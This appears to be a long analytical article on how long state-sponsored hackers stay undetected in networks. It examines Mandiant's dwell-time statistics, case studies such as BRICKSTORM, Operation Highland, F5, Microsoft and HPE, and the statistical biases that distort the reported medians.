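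An IT worker needs no backdoor and may set off no security alarm, because signing in and changing code are part of the job. To detect the intrusion, the employer has to discover that the employee is not who they claim to be. In the cases Mandiant had handled by its 2025 edition, the workers had mostly done the jobs they were hired for. They have an incentive to stay undetected because they collect a salary for each month they remain.

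In several cases in the second half of 2024, some of these workers also copied confidential data and threatened to publish it after their employers had discovered and dismissed them. This extortion followed detection, so it didn't shorten the dwell time the way a ransom note does. Many of the workers also had permission to change code or administer systems. An intruder with this access can start observing valuable systems almost as soon as the job begins, whereas a hacker who enters through a firewall first has to find a way to reach them.

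Malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the 2025 cases in which Mandiant could establish how the intruder got in. Most of them were North Korean IT workers, who are numerous enough to affect dwell-time statistics. An estimate should include these workers if it covers all state-sponsored intruders, but exclude them if it covers only hackers who break in.

### Patient criminals and destructive states

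Some criminals are as patient as spies. In Asia and the Pacific, Mandiant found financially motivated groups that had studied their victims for months before diverting payments. Criminals planning this kind of fraud have to learn who approves payments and what a normal invoice looks like. Mandiant names these groups, alongside espionage cases, as a likely reason why the region's median dwell time rose from 6 days to 15 in 2025. Victims of email payment fraud tend to notice quickly, according to SecurityWeek's coverage of the 2019 edition of Mandiant's report, but the intruder may have been reading their email long before the money went missing.

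Thieves who demand money without encrypting anything, like those who broke into Oracle's business software, can also wait longer than ransomware crews. In 2025, attackers' messages revealed 10% of the cases without ransomware, up from 5% a year earlier. By the inferred counts, these cases made up more than half of all those that attackers revealed in 2025.

States sometimes want the victim to notice an intrusion. According to Mandiant, APT44, a Russian military intelligence group also called Sandworm, spies but has also carried out nearly all the disruptive and destructive cyberattacks on Ukraine over the past decade. It cut off electricity there in the winters of 2015 and 2016. In 2017 it timed NotPetya, an attack that spread around the world, to coincide with Ukraine's Constitution Day. Such an attack ends the dwell time on a date the intruder chooses, as a ransom note does. The group may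 have entered only days earlier or waited months for the right occasion.

A group's purpose can also change. APT45, a North Korean group active since at least 2009, began with espionage against governments and defence companies and later turned to making money as well. Mandiant believes with moderate confidence that the group has helped develop ransomware. The 122-day median is a reasonable first estimate of dwell time for an operation meant to collect information, but a poor one when the same state's hackers have orders to steal money or cause damage.

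## Dwell times across whole espionage campaigns

The 122-day median for espionage covers both careful and careless groups. To measure one group's dwell time, investigators gather the break-ins that share its backdoor, control servers or habits, and average how long each lasted undetected. In 2013, Mandiant calculated an average of 356 days for a Chinese group. Its average for the BRICKSTORM intrusions of 2025 was 393 days.

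### APT1 and its 141 victims

The earlier figure comes from Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), an account of a group that had broken into at least 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. The intruders took blueprints, test results, pricing documents and executives' email, and returned to the same networks over months or years. They copied 6.5 terabytes from one organisation in ten months. They kept access for 356 days on average, and for 1,764 days (four years and ten months) in the longest case.

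Mandiant identified the group as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The intruders worked through networks in Shanghai, where the unit has its main building. Of the remote logins to their own servers that Mandiant observed, 97% came from computers with a Chinese keyboard setting. A month earlier, China's defence ministry had dismissed such accusations as groundless.

The average covers only 91 of the 141 victims. At the other 50, either the group was still active or Mandiant didn't know when its activity had stopped. Leaving out unfinished stays tends to make an average too low, because a long stay is more likely than a short one to be unfinished on any given date. Suppose a group breaks into two companies at the start of every month and stays for one month in the first and 24 months in the second. The true average is 12.5 months, but after seven years, 23 stays are unfinished, all of them long,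 and the finished ones average 10.7 months.

Mandiant also seems to have measured each stay up to the group's last known activity, which is not quite dwell time, since intruders can leave before anyone detects them or stay active afterwards. Excluding the longest stay would change the result little, with the other 90 averaging 340 days.

### The cases behind the 393 days

Yoder and colleagues published the BRICKSTORM average in September 2025. Mandiant had been investigating the break-ins since March. The victims included law firms, software providers, other technology companies, and outsourcers, which run functions such as payroll or customer service for other businesses.

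The number of cases, the median stay and the longest stay are unpublished. If there were ten cases and one lasted 1,500 days, the other nine would average only 270, so it's unclear whether the 393-day average reflects a normal stay for the campaign or one or two extreme ones. Mandiant's percentages imply that only 25 of all its cases from 2025 lasted more than a year, which suggests a few dozen BRICKSTORM cases at most. The Hacker News' *Dell RecoverPoint for VMs Zero-Day CVE-2026-22769 Exploited Since Mid-2024* (2026) quotes a Mandiant manager's figure of "less than a dozen" affected organisations, which counts victims of a related group's exploitation of a flaw in a Dell backup product, not BRICKSTORM cases.

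Yoder and colleagues also don't explain how they dated the end of an intrusion when someone had already removed the backdoor and investigators found it only in old backups. If they used the date of discovery, the average may include time after the intruders had left.

The cases are probably less independent of one another than ordinary break-ins. Once investigators can recognise a backdoor, they look for it at many companies and may end several stays within a few months. Several Mandiant customers found BRICKSTORM by searching their backups for its code. The length of a stay that ends this way depends mostly on when the intruders got in and when the search began. A steady daily chance of detection calculated from the 393 days would therefore be wrong for a company where nobody has searched.

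### How the intruders avoided detection

The intruders put their backdoors on network appliances, which few people were watching. These devices can't run EDR and are often missing from a company's equipment inventory, and many don't send their logs to the central system that security staff monitor. The intruders named BRICKSTORM's files after legitimate parts of each device and altered the start-up scripts so that the backdoor restarted with the device.

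The intruders moved around with valid passwords, which made them look like administrators. At one victim, they added a program to the vCenter login page that could record passwords as administrators typed them. The program ran only in memory, and they installed it without the restart it would normally require. At another victim, traces on a password vault matched a tool that extracts all its passwords. When the intruders needed a new account to install the backdoor, they created one and deleted it soon afterwards. In the log that Yoder and colleagues published, the account existed for less than 13 minutes.

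The intruders read email through an application with permission to open any mailbox in the organisation, so they didn't have to sign in as each employee. Microsoft's logs record this kind of access, but someone has to look for it. Yoder and colleagues suggest checking whether an application has mostly opened the mailboxes of a few important people over several days.

The BRICKSTORM intruders also made it hard to use evidence from one victim to find them at another. They used different control domains and different copies of the malware for each victim, so a company that searches its records for published domains and file fingerprints is unlikely to find a match. Such searches were more useful against APT1, because Mandiant published more than 3,000 domain names, addresses and file fingerprints tied to that group in 2013. Some of the BRICKSTORM control servers ran on Cloudflare and Heroku,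 platforms that many legitimate businesses use. The intruders connected through commercial VPN services and, it appears, a network of hacked home and small-office routers. Defenders have had more success with rules that recognise code shared by different copies of the backdoor, and with searches for odd behaviour, such as a firewall logging in to a Windows desktop.

The intruders typically kept two or more spare footholds, which delayed eviction more than detection. A company that cleaned the one active appliance could believe the intruders had gone while they still had access through another. The copy of BRICKSTORM with a timer set to keep it silent for months had a similar purpose. It can't have lengthened the dwell time at that victim, because the investigation was already under way. Mandiant reported only one such copy. A timer used from the beginning of an intrusion could make detection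 harder, because a backdoor that contacts nobody leaves no network traffic to notice.

By early 2026, the related group that exploited the Dell flaw had started to replace BRICKSTORM with GRIMBOLT, a backdoor that is harder to analyse. According to Help Net Security's *China-linked hackers exploited Dell zero-day since 2024 (CVE-2026-22769)* (2026), Google's analysts could not tell whether the group had planned the change or was reacting to the investigations. An average dwell time for "BRICKSTORM cases" will leave out victims whose intruders have switched entirely to GRIMBOLT, even if the intruders never lost access.

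### What they were looking for

Yoder and colleagues think the intruders' reasons for copying source code and reading the email of developers, administrators and other selected people varied by industry. Source code from technology companies can help a spy agency find unknown flaws in products that thousands of other organisations use. The analysts have high confidence that the intruders at online software providers wanted customers' data or a way into customers' networks. At law firms, the intruders mainly sought information on American national security and international trade.

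A long stay helps with some of these aims much more than others. A group can copy a code repository in minutes, but a trade dispute produces new correspondence every day until it ends, and access to a software provider stays useful as long as the provider has customers worth spying on. A group that wanted only one copy of a repository would have had little reason to stay for 393 days.

### A government investigation of one victim

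In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a joint analysis of the backdoor. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) covers 11 samples, three of which the agencies added later that month. The agencies attribute the intrusions to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, a link that Mandiant describes only as "suspected". They found that the victims were mainly in government services and information technology.

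CISA itself investigated one of the break-ins. On 11 April 2024, the intruders entered an internet-facing web server through a backdoor already on it. The same day, they moved to a domain controller and copied its password database. On 12 April, they reached a second domain controller, on the internal network, and copied that database too. From it they obtained an account belonging to the outside company that managed the victim's IT, and they used this account to enter vCenter, where they installed BRICKSTORM. They also stole cryptographic keys from a server that confirms users' identities to other services.

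The intruders had access until at least 3 September 2025, 510 days after the first recorded activity. They may have had it for longer, because CISA doesn't know how they first got into the web server or when they put the backdoor there, and 3 September is only the last date on which it could confirm their use of BRICKSTORM.

The intruders could have observed the network for nearly all of those 510 days, since they had its internal passwords by the second day and were using the BRICKSTORM backdoor before the end of the month. The backdoor helped them keep their access by checking whether it was still running properly and reinstalling or restarting itself if it wasn't.

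Nextgov's *China is using advanced ‘Brickstorm’ malware against government and IT orgs* (2025) compares the case with the breach of the technology company F5, where hackers had reportedly been inside since 2023.

### VerdantBamboo

The security firm Volexity found another long intrusion in September 2025, while investigating a break-in at an unnamed company. The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings in June 2026. Volexity calls the group behind it VerdantBamboo and believes it overlaps with UNC5221, the cluster to which Google's analysts attributed the BRICKSTORM campaign, and with Warp Panda, which the security firm CrowdStrike tracks.

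The intruders had been inside the company's network for at least 18 months (about 550 days). They had installed BRICKSTORM on an appliance that synchronises the company's files with online storage. From there, they used stolen passwords to enter the company's Microsoft 365 accounts. Because these connections came from the company's own network, they resembled ordinary traffic and could get past rules that block sign-ins from unfamiliar places.

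After the first clean-up, the group came back. It signed in to the firewall with stolen administrator credentials, gave itself VPN access and installed two more backdoors on a storage device, one apparently as a reserve. Investigators later discovered that the group had also infected a firewall at the outside company that managed the victim's IT, at around the same time as it infected the file appliance. Volexity believes the group first reached the victim this way. A company can't find such a foothold by searching only its own network.

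The dwell time still ends in September 2025, when investigators found the intruders. The total time the intruders could read the company's mail also includes the period after they returned.

Both stays were longer than Mandiant's average, but they are weak evidence that the average is too low. Investigators are more likely to write up a remarkable intrusion than an ordinary one. The two victims are also anonymous, so either could be among the cases Mandiant averaged.

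### What 90-day logs leave out

Suppose an intruder enters a company's network on 4 August 2024 and staff detect the intrusion 393 days later, on 1 September 2025. If the company keeps its logs for 90 days, the oldest record dates from 3 June 2025, about ten months after the break-in. Investigators see an intruder who already has passwords and knows the network, but they can't tell from the logs how the intruder got in.

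| Log retention | Oldest surviving record | Days of the stay without logs | Share of the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 25 August 2025 | 386 | 98% |
| 90 days | 3 June 2025 | 303 | 77% |
| 180 days | 5 March 2025 | 213 | 54% |
| 360 days | 6 September 2024 | 33 | 8% |

To calculate an average of 393 days, Mandiant must therefore have had longer logs in some cases or dated the intrusions from other traces, such as files in old backups. Investigators can use those traces to establish that a backdoor was present on a certain date, but can learn little from them about what the intruder did with it.

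Missing logs can hide what the intruder stole as well as when the intrusion began. If the intruder in the example copied the source code in October 2024, neither the 90-day nor the 180-day logs would contain any sign of it. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst case and disclose it to customers. Logs also keep expiring after the discovery. If staff take 30 days to realise they should preserve them, the company loses records of another 30 days of the intruder's activity.

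Keeping logs for longer helps only if the device wrote them and the intruder didn't delete them. Many network appliances have little storage, so Mandiant recommends sending their records to a central store. But a central store can't preserve events that were never recorded. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that Warp Panda exploited a flaw in VMware ESX, the software that runs a company's virtual servers, and that doing so greatly reduced the audit records of its activity. CrowdStrike last saw this in an intrusion in early 2026, and Broadcom, which makes ESX, released a fix in July.

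### How 393 and 122 days fit together

Mandiant's 393 days is the mean dwell time for the unusually stealthy BRICKSTORM campaign, while its 122 days is the median for all the espionage cases it investigated in 2025. Both figures can come from the same set of intrusions. Suppose a firm investigates nine espionage cases, with dwell times of 10, 25, 60, 90, 122, 200, 280, 390 and 509 days, and the three longest involve BRICKSTORM. The median of all nine is 122 days, and the mean of the three BRICKSTORM cases is 393.

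The mean of all nine is 187 days, so the gap in this example comes partly from the choice of statistic and partly from the choice of cases. A rough calculation gives a similar split for the real figures. If the chance of detection were the same every day, the mean would be the median divided by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so a median of 122 days would correspond to a mean of about 176. By this estimate, the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed a little over twice as long as spies in general. The real ratio may be smaller, because a few very long stays would raise the mean for all espionage cases above 176 days.

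By the same conversion, APT1's mean of 356 days corresponds to a median of about 247, close to Mandiant's 2012 median of 243 for all its cases. BRICKSTORM's mean corresponds to a median of about 272 days, in a year when the median was 122 for espionage and 14 for all cases. Because APT1's stays were close to normal for their time and BRICKSTORM's were exceptionally long, the difference of only 37 days between their means is poor evidence that defenders made no progress against spies in the intervening twelve years.

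## Long intrusions reconstructed case by case

If enough of its dates are public, a single case can show details that an average like BRICKSTORM's 393 days can't, including how the intruder stayed hidden and what they reached in the first week and in the last. The table lists four intrusions that the victims or their investigators attribute to state-linked groups. "Press only" marks dates that come from anonymous sources in news reports.

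| Victim | Earliest evidence | Detection | Days between | Who noticed | What the intruders reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed infrastructure operator (Operation Highland) | 2016 | Date unpublished; report in June 2026 | Nearly ten years | Unclear | Login software and passwords on an isolated network |
| F5, a maker of network equipment | Late 2023 (press only) | 9 August 2025 | About 590–680 (press only) | Unpublished | Product source code and details of unfixed flaws |
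| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | May 2023 | 12 December 2023, after an earlier warning in June | 195–225 | An outsider, both times | Employees' email and some shared files |
| Microsoft | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 43–53 | Its own security team | Senior leaders' email, and later source code |

The ranges count "late November" as 20 to 30 November and "late 2023" as October to December. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), which reprints Microsoft's filings to the American stock market regulator, lists 27 November as the starting day. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) lists 14 May for HPE. Neither company's filing names a day, so the 46 and 212 days calculated from these dates are more precise than the evidence supports.

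### Operation Highland

Sygnia, a security firm that investigates break-ins, published the longest of these cases in June 2026 under the name Operation Highland. It attributes the intrusion to Velvet Ant, a group it links to China. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, reports that the intruders had altered the software that controls who can log in. The victim is anonymous, though Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, describes it as a provider of critical national infrastructure.

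The intruders wanted to reach a part of the network that had no direct connection to the internet. They began on servers that were directly connected, where they installed tools disguised as ordinary system processes. They then changed a web server's settings so that it passed certain requests inwards to a second server. A program there connected to machines in the isolated part and ran the intruders' commands on them. The isolated part still accepted logins from elsewhere in the organisation. Muncaster calls it "air-gapped", but a truly air-gapped network has no link to any other network.

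Programs on a Linux machine usually check passwords through a shared set of components called PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules). The intruders replaced the main component with their own versions. These still accepted staff passwords, but some also accepted a secret password, and some recorded usernames and passwords as staff signed in. The intruders also replaced parts of OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in remotely, with versions that recorded passwords and every command typed. They also added their own digital keys to the lists of keys that servers accept in place of a password.

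Security software mostly raises an alarm for known malicious files or odd machine behaviour, and it had little chance to detect either here. The altered files had the names of programs found on nearly every Linux machine, and they worked normally for staff. Sygnia's analysts explain in Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* that these components write no unusual log entries when backdoored. An intruder who signed in with the secret password looked like an administrator starting work. The isolated machines also did not need to contact a suspicious internet address, because the commands reached them through the organisation's own servers.

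Searching for known bad files would not have helped much either. Sygnia found nine versions of the main PAM component, each built separately, so a fingerprint of one would not have matched the others. (Muncaster writes that the intruders replaced nine modules, but the analysts' own words describe nine variants of one.)

A different kind of search could have ended the intrusion in any of those years. The Hacker News (2026) recommends comparing login programs with known-good copies and raising an alert whenever they change, but apparently nobody did this for most of a decade. The daily chance of detection was close to zero, partly because the intruders were skilled and partly because staff did not routinely check the login programs. Sygnia's analysts suggest that isolation itself can create a false sense of security.

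Investigators traced activity back to 2016 with the help of commands and stolen passwords that an older version of the intruders' altered OpenSSH software had recorded. The victim's ordinary logs, which defenders usually rely on, are unlikely to have lasted ten years.

The exact dwell time is still uncertain. Muncaster credits Sygnia with discovering the breach, but no published account gives the date of detection or explains what prompted the investigation. An intrusion first traceable to 2016 and detected in 2025 would have lasted between eight and ten years, which fits Sygnia's phrase "near-decade". The intruders must also have broken into the outer servers before they reached the isolated part, but Sygnia's report doesn't explain how or when.

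Traces show that the intruders were in the network in 2016 and in recent years, but it is less clear how often they used their access in between. Their software existed in older and newer versions, which suggests that somebody maintained it, and one keystroke log went back more than five years.

Removing the intruders was slow and risky. Resetting passwords first would have achieved nothing, because the altered software would have recorded the new ones. Replacing the software could lock administrators out of machines that the organisation needed to keep running. Most of these machines had no internet access, so they couldn't download clean copies, and they ran several versions of Linux. Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse replacing the software, then prepared the replacement separately for each machine.

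Velvet Ant had used neglected equipment before. In 2024, Sygnia found the group using F5's BIG-IP devices as control servers inside a victim's network, and later that year it reported that the group had put a backdoor on Cisco network switches. According to The Hacker News, whenever defenders find one of the group's footholds, it moves to equipment they watch less closely. If so, dwell time measured to the first detection may understate how long Velvet Ant had access.

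### F5

F5's BIG-IP products direct traffic to large organisations' applications and control who can use them. F5 disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a regulatory filing, that it had learned on 9 August 2025 of a state intruder with "long-term, persistent access" to its systems. The intruder had reached the BIG-IP development environment and the platform where engineers keep technical knowledge. The stolen files included some BIG-IP source code and information about flaws F5 was still fixing.

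F5's filing gives no starting date. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025) cites anonymous sources who say F5 told customers that the hackers had been in its network for at least 12 months. A few days later, Insurance Journal (2025), also citing anonymous sources, reported that the break-in began in late 2023. The accounts are compatible, but only the second allows an estimate of the full stay, roughly 20 months. The same sources blame Chinese state-backed hackers using BRICKSTORM. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and F5's filing names no country.

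F5 hired Mandiant to help with the investigation, and Mandiant published its 393-day average dwell time for BRICKSTORM the following month. That average may therefore include the F5 intrusion. If so, the F5 case is not independent evidence that such intrusions last a long time.

One person cited by Insurance Journal said the hackers entered through F5's own BIG-IP software, moved to its VMware servers and then went almost silent for more than a year. The person called this a common way to outlast companies that delete logs after about a year. If the account is right, the intruders were active for at most about eight months of their 20-month dwell time.

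The apparent silence may only reflect missing logs, but some evidence from 2023 must have survived, or nobody could have dated the break-in.

An intruder who stays silent for a year while logs expire learns nothing new in that time, and one who reads new mail every week keeps creating log entries. Waiting therefore works much better for someone who wants to copy source code and hide how they got in than for a rival who wants to follow a company's research as it happens.

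Expired logs also weaken some of F5's reassurances. The company reported no evidence that anyone had altered its source code or the systems that build its products, and two outside firms reviewed that finding. The firms could examine the code itself, so the conclusion doesn't depend on old logs alone. F5 likewise found no evidence that the intruders had reached its customer-management, financial or support systems. That finding would have rested mostly on access records, and any that had expired before August 2025 could not have shown a theft in 2023.

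In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), the company's head of security wrote that "our controls were uneven". The anonymous sources said that the hackers had exploited F5 software left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, and that F5's staff had not followed the security guidelines the company gives its customers. F5 has since put EDR on its own BIG-IP devices at the edge of its corporate network and begun to offer the same protection to customers. This would remove one of the blind spots that the BRICKSTORM intruders relied on, at least on BIG-IP devices.

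The US Justice Department had decided that a delay was warranted, so the breach became public on 15 October, 67 days after F5 learned of it. That day, F5 also disclosed a flaw that it believed could only disrupt BIG-IP devices. It revised this assessment in March 2026 because attackers were using the flaw to run their own commands on the devices without logging in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) gives no evidence that these attackers used the stolen files, and the October fix works. Still, F5 took five months to recognise how serious the flaw was, so early statements about what a thief could do with stolen technical information deserve caution.

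The 2026 attackers also tampered with the program that checks a BIG-IP device for altered files. Comparing files with clean copies could have exposed Velvet Ant, but because of this kind of tampering, it is safer to run the comparison on a different machine from the one being checked.

### Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise

The same group broke into Microsoft and HPE. Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard, and the American and British governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It was in Microsoft's email for about seven weeks before anyone noticed, and in HPE's for about seven months.

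Microsoft (2024) reports that the intruders tried a small number of likely passwords on a limited set of accounts, slowly enough to avoid triggering a lockout. They routed the attempts through home internet connections, so the traffic came from addresses that ordinary people also use. They got in through an old test account that had no multifactor authentication, the second check that normally follows a password.

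The account held little of value, but the intruders used it to take over an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate network. They created more applications and used the old one to grant the new ones access to employees' mailboxes. The BRICKSTORM intruders read email in much the same way.

Microsoft's security team detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and cut off the group's access to the mailboxes about a day later. The team identified the activity from logs of how programs had opened mailboxes, and already knew the group's habits well from earlier investigations. A search for known malicious internet addresses would have failed because the addresses changed too often.

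The intruders first looked for email about Midnight Blizzard itself, according to Microsoft (2024). They took messages from senior leaders and from security and legal staff. They may have learned from the security team's email what investigators knew and when to change methods, but they were still detected.

The attack continued after the early detection. A week after finding the intruders, Microsoft had no evidence that they had reached source code or AI systems. On 8 March, 56 days after detection, it reported that the attack was still under way and that the group had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. It didn't mention AI systems in that report. Employees and customers had shared passwords and other secrets by email. In February, the group guessed passwords at up to ten times January's already large volume.

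The dwell time is still about seven weeks, although the group reached the source code only later.

HPE was first warned in June 2023 that intruders had copied a limited number of its shared files as early as May. It called in outside experts and took steps to remove them. On 12 December it received another warning, about its email, and found that the theft from mailboxes had also begun in May. HPE believes the two episodes are probably related.

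If the two HPE incidents were one intrusion, its dwell time arguably ended in June, after 60 days at most. If the email theft counts separately, its dwell time was 195 to 225 days. The table uses the longer figure because HPE didn't know about the email access until December. An incident-response firm could reasonably record either, and that choice can move a case from one column of a yearly table to another.

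HPE has not named whoever warned it. Microsoft alerted other organisations to the same group using what it learned from its own breach, but it discovered that breach a month after HPE's second warning, so somebody must already have had other evidence of the group's activity. HPE's two warnings fit the pattern in Mandiant's figures, where intrusions reported by outsiders have lasted longer than those that victims find themselves.

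### Whether a large security budget helped

The seven-week intrusion at Microsoft is good evidence that state intruders don't inevitably stay for months, but weaker evidence that money was the reason for the shorter stay. None of these companies has published what it spent on the systems the intruders used, and total budgets wouldn't show whether that spending mattered. A large company also has more old accounts and test systems to lose track of.

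Board Cybersecurity's *F5, INC. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025) reprints F5's description of its security programme, which includes a dedicated security chief, continuous monitoring, outside testing, internal audits and a board risk committee that meets at least four times a year. Such a programme can still leave an exposed device unpatched. F5 filed the description three months after discovering an intruder who had been in its systems for a year or more.

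Microsoft had advantages that few other companies have. It makes the email system that the intruders attacked, its analysts had followed this group for years, and it had the necessary logs. Microsoft had extended the same kind of logging to more of its customers only in 2023, so some organisations attacked that year may have had no comparable records.

HPE is a useful comparison because the intruders were the same, although their methods may have differed. HPE also had outside experts and knew from June that the group had been in its systems, but its June investigation did not uncover the email theft. The important factor at Microsoft seems to have been that someone with the right logs examined the right activity, which apparently didn't happen at HPE until a second warning arrived.

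### What intruders reached early and late

At HPE, the intruders were copying files and email in the first month for which there is evidence. At Microsoft, they took senior leaders' email within seven weeks and source code later. At the government victim that CISA investigated, the intruders had stolen internal passwords by the second day. In Operation Highland, the first surviving traces come from a network that the intruders could reach only through other systems, so they had already done much of the difficult work by 2016.

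The F5 case is harder to classify because the company's filing gives no date for the theft of its source code, which could have happened before or after the reported silence. If it happened before, faster detection would have prevented it only by catching the intruders within their first few months.

A shorter dwell time therefore limits further theft but does not undo earlier theft. If HPE had found the email theft after seven weeks, it would have kept about five months of later correspondence private. Stolen email can also contain the passwords for the next break-in, as Microsoft learned. Even a company that detects an intruder quickly has to treat every secret in the stolen messages as compromised and replace it before the intruder tries it.

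### How unusual stays of this length are

Mandiant's figures give a rough sense of how unusual each stay is. If the daily chance of detection were constant, the share of intrusions still hidden after *t* days would be 2^(−*t*/122) based on the 122-day median for espionage, or *e*^(−*t*/393) based on BRICKSTORM's 393-day mean. The table applies both formulas, using approximate midpoints for the three shorter stays and nine years for Operation Highland.

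| Intrusion | Days | Still hidden, 122-day median | Still hidden, 393-day mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 48 | 76% | 89% |
| HPE | 210 | 30% | 59% |
| F5 | 635 | 3% | 20% |
| Operation Highland | 3,287 | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 4,300 |

Under the first formula, about a quarter of spies would be caught within seven weeks, as those at Microsoft were, so Microsoft's result is good but not extraordinary. The intruders' stay at F5 looks rare for espionage in general but ordinary for a BRICKSTORM case.

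Operation Highland's well-documented stay of nine years is enough to reject the idea that all spies face the same steady chance of detection. If they did, a stay that long would be expected about once in 130 million espionage intrusions. Nobody has investigated that many, and Mandiant's whole caseload for 2025 was probably about 412. Some intruders must reach a position where a security team's ordinary work almost never exposes them, and from then on the median for other cases is a poor guide to how long they will last.

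Operation Highland is a single case, so it can't show what share of intruders reach such a position. The share could be one in 20 or one in 2,000. Long stays also attract more publicity than short ones. Three of these intrusions became public through filings by US-listed companies, and the fourth because Sygnia published its findings without naming the victim. An intrusion at an unlisted company whose investigators published nothing would not appear in the table, however long it lasted.

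## What the reported figures miss

Mandiant's 122-day median dwell time for espionage covers only detected intrusions at victims that hired Mandiant, and investigators counted each stay from the oldest trace they could find. Most of the resulting errors probably make the median shorter than the time spies typically stay hidden, though some make it longer.

### The median as a daily chance of detection

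A simple model with a constant daily chance of detection makes the size of each error easier to judge. If half of all intruders are still hidden after 122 days, the detection rate *h* is:

*h* = ln 2 / 122 = 0.0057 per day

Defenders therefore find about 0.57% of the remaining intruders each day. At this daily rate, *h*, the mean stay is 1/*h*, or 176 days, and *e*^(−365*h*), or 12.6%, of stays last longer than a year.

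The model assumes that all intruders face the same rate and that this rate never changes. It also assumes that someone eventually detects every intruder, that investigators have the right start dates, and that the number of break-ins is steady from year to year. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time gives a rough idea of how far the true median could be from 122 days.

### Intruders nobody detects

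Some undetected intruders are still in the network. Others took what they wanted and left, or lost their access when the company replaced an infected machine for unrelated reasons. Several of the BRICKSTORM intrusions could easily have gone uncounted, because someone had removed the backdoor and only old backups revealed it.

Suppose nobody ever detects 30% of spies, while the other 70% face the constant rate. The share of all spies detected by day *t* is then:

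0.7 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/122))

Half of all intruders are detected within about 220 days, so that is the median time to detection, although the published figure is 122 days. If fewer than half are ever detected, there is no median.

The 30% is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real share, and a firm's own cases can't reveal it.

The calculation also gives the time until detection, which can be much longer than the stay of a spy who leaves undetected. A spy who copies one set of files and leaves after a week may never be detected. Short visits are common in at least one related setting, hijacked work accounts. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020), attackers were active for less than a day in about half of the 159 hijacked accounts, and for at least a week in 37%. These figures cover single accounts rather than whole networks, however, and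 some of these attackers were sending phishing emails rather than collecting information. The assumption of a long stay is more reasonable for a spy who wants to follow a company's work over time.

### Lost start dates

Expired logs can only shorten a reported stay, but they affect the median less than the mean. If investigators can trace a 600-day stay back only 400 days, the mean falls and the median doesn't change. The median falls only when lost records move a case from above it to below it. With a median of 122 days, this can happen if logs go back 90 days but not if they go back 180.

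Suppose 20% of espionage victims have 90 days of logs and no older evidence. Every longer stay at these companies looks like a 90-day stay, so all the reported stays above 122 days must come from the other 80% of victims. If the true median is *M*, then:

0.8 × 2^(−122/*M*) = 0.5

This gives a true median of about 180 days. If only 10% of victims are in this position, it is about 144.

Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for durations that are only partly known, can correct some of this error. Suppose investigators have five cases of 10, 40, 71, 120 and 300 days, but the 71-day figure is a minimum because the earlier logs were gone. The ordinary median is 71 days. Survival analysis instead estimates the share of intruders still hidden over time. After the detections on days 10 and 40, that share is 60%. The uncertain case drops out of the calculation on day 71, which leaves two.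 Defenders detect one of those two on day 120, which halves the share to 30%. The corrected median is 120 days because that is when the share first falls below 50%.

To use survival analysis, a firm has to record for each case whether it found the actual start of the intrusion or only the oldest surviving trace. Nobody appears to have published a peer-reviewed survival analysis of state-sponsored intrusions. Even a good one would not correct for undetected intrusions, because they are not in the data.

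### Counting cases in the year of detection

Mandiant groups cases by year of investigation, so intruders' stays look shorter than they are when break-ins are becoming more common. Suppose there are 100 break-ins in 2023, 200 in 2024 and 400 in 2025, and defenders detect half of each year's intruders immediately and the other half two years later. In 2025 they detect 200 new intruders and 50 who entered in 2023. Immediate detections make up 80% of that year's cases, although only half of all intruders are detected immediately.

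The same thing happens in the constant-rate model. If break-ins double every year, an intruder detected today after *d* days entered when break-ins were less frequent by a factor of 2^(−*d*/365). Long stays are therefore rarer among today's detections than among intrusions in general, and the true median *M* satisfies:

1/122 = 1/*M* + 1/365

The true median is about 183 days. The calculation assumes that break-ins have doubled every year for longer than almost any intruder stays, and that newer and older intruders are equally hard to detect. If break-ins halved every year, the error would be in the opposite direction and the true median would be about 91 days.

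Growth and undetected intruders can occur together. The table gives the median time to detection, in days, consistent with a published figure of 122.

| Share never detected | Break-ins steady | Break-ins up 25% a year | Break-ins double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 137 | 183 |
| 10% | 143 | 160 | 214 |
| 20% | 173 | 193 | 259 |
| 30% | 220 | 247 | 331 |

Growth in espionage break-ins is hard to measure, partly because recent ones are still coming to light. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research that used breach records from eight American states to separate real changes in frequency from delays in reporting. Because of these delays, a count of last year's known breaches is too low. Larger breaches took longer to report, so some of the most serious ones are likely to be missing.

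### When a new search method raises the figures

Reported dwell times can also rise because defenders get better at finding old intrusions. Suppose ordinary monitoring detects 20 intrusions a year, with a median dwell time of 122 days, and misses another five. After four years, the 20 missed intrusions are still hidden, and have been for two years on average. Someone then publishes a scanner that finds all the hidden intrusions at once. That year's figures contain 40 cases, and the median rises to about 287 days.

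Twenty companies can now remove a spy they didn't know about, which is a large improvement in security, but the published median has more than doubled. The next year there is no backlog, and if companies keep using the scanner, they find new intruders of this kind early and the median falls below 122 days.

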